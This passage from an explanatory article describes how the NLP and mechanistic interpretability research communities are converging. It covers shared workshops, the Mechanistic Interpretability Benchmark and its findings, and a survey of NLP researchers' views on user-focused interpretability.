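Workshop organizers have also come from both communities. Geva, Geiger and Nanda helped organize the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024. Mosbach, Wiegreffe, Geva and Ian Tenney, one of the creators of Google's Language Interpretability Tool, helped organize a workshop on actionable interpretability at the same conference in 2025.

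Methods from the two traditions can now also be compared on the same tasks, which was hardly possible when one group evaluated circuits and the other evaluated probes. In 2025 Aaron Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and BlackboxNLP used it for a public competition that year. One part of the benchmark measures how well a method finds the components responsible for a behaviour. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best on this part. The other part uses Geiger's interchange interventions to measure how well a method finds a variable of a known algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than ordinary neurons.

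The remaining differences are partly matters of taste. NLP researchers use linguistics and formal language theory more often, while mechanistic researchers tend to follow Anthropic's latest work. The shared label makes the overlap look larger than it is. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that NLP researchers had practical reasons to adopt it, since students and funders were looking for mechanistic interpretability. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* found only 23 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", partly because many relevant papers don't use the term or appear only on blogs.

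User research has merged much less. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey of 138 people in NLP, 66 percent gave explaining models to users as a reason interpretability matters, but respondents also listed human-centred work among the things missing from the field.
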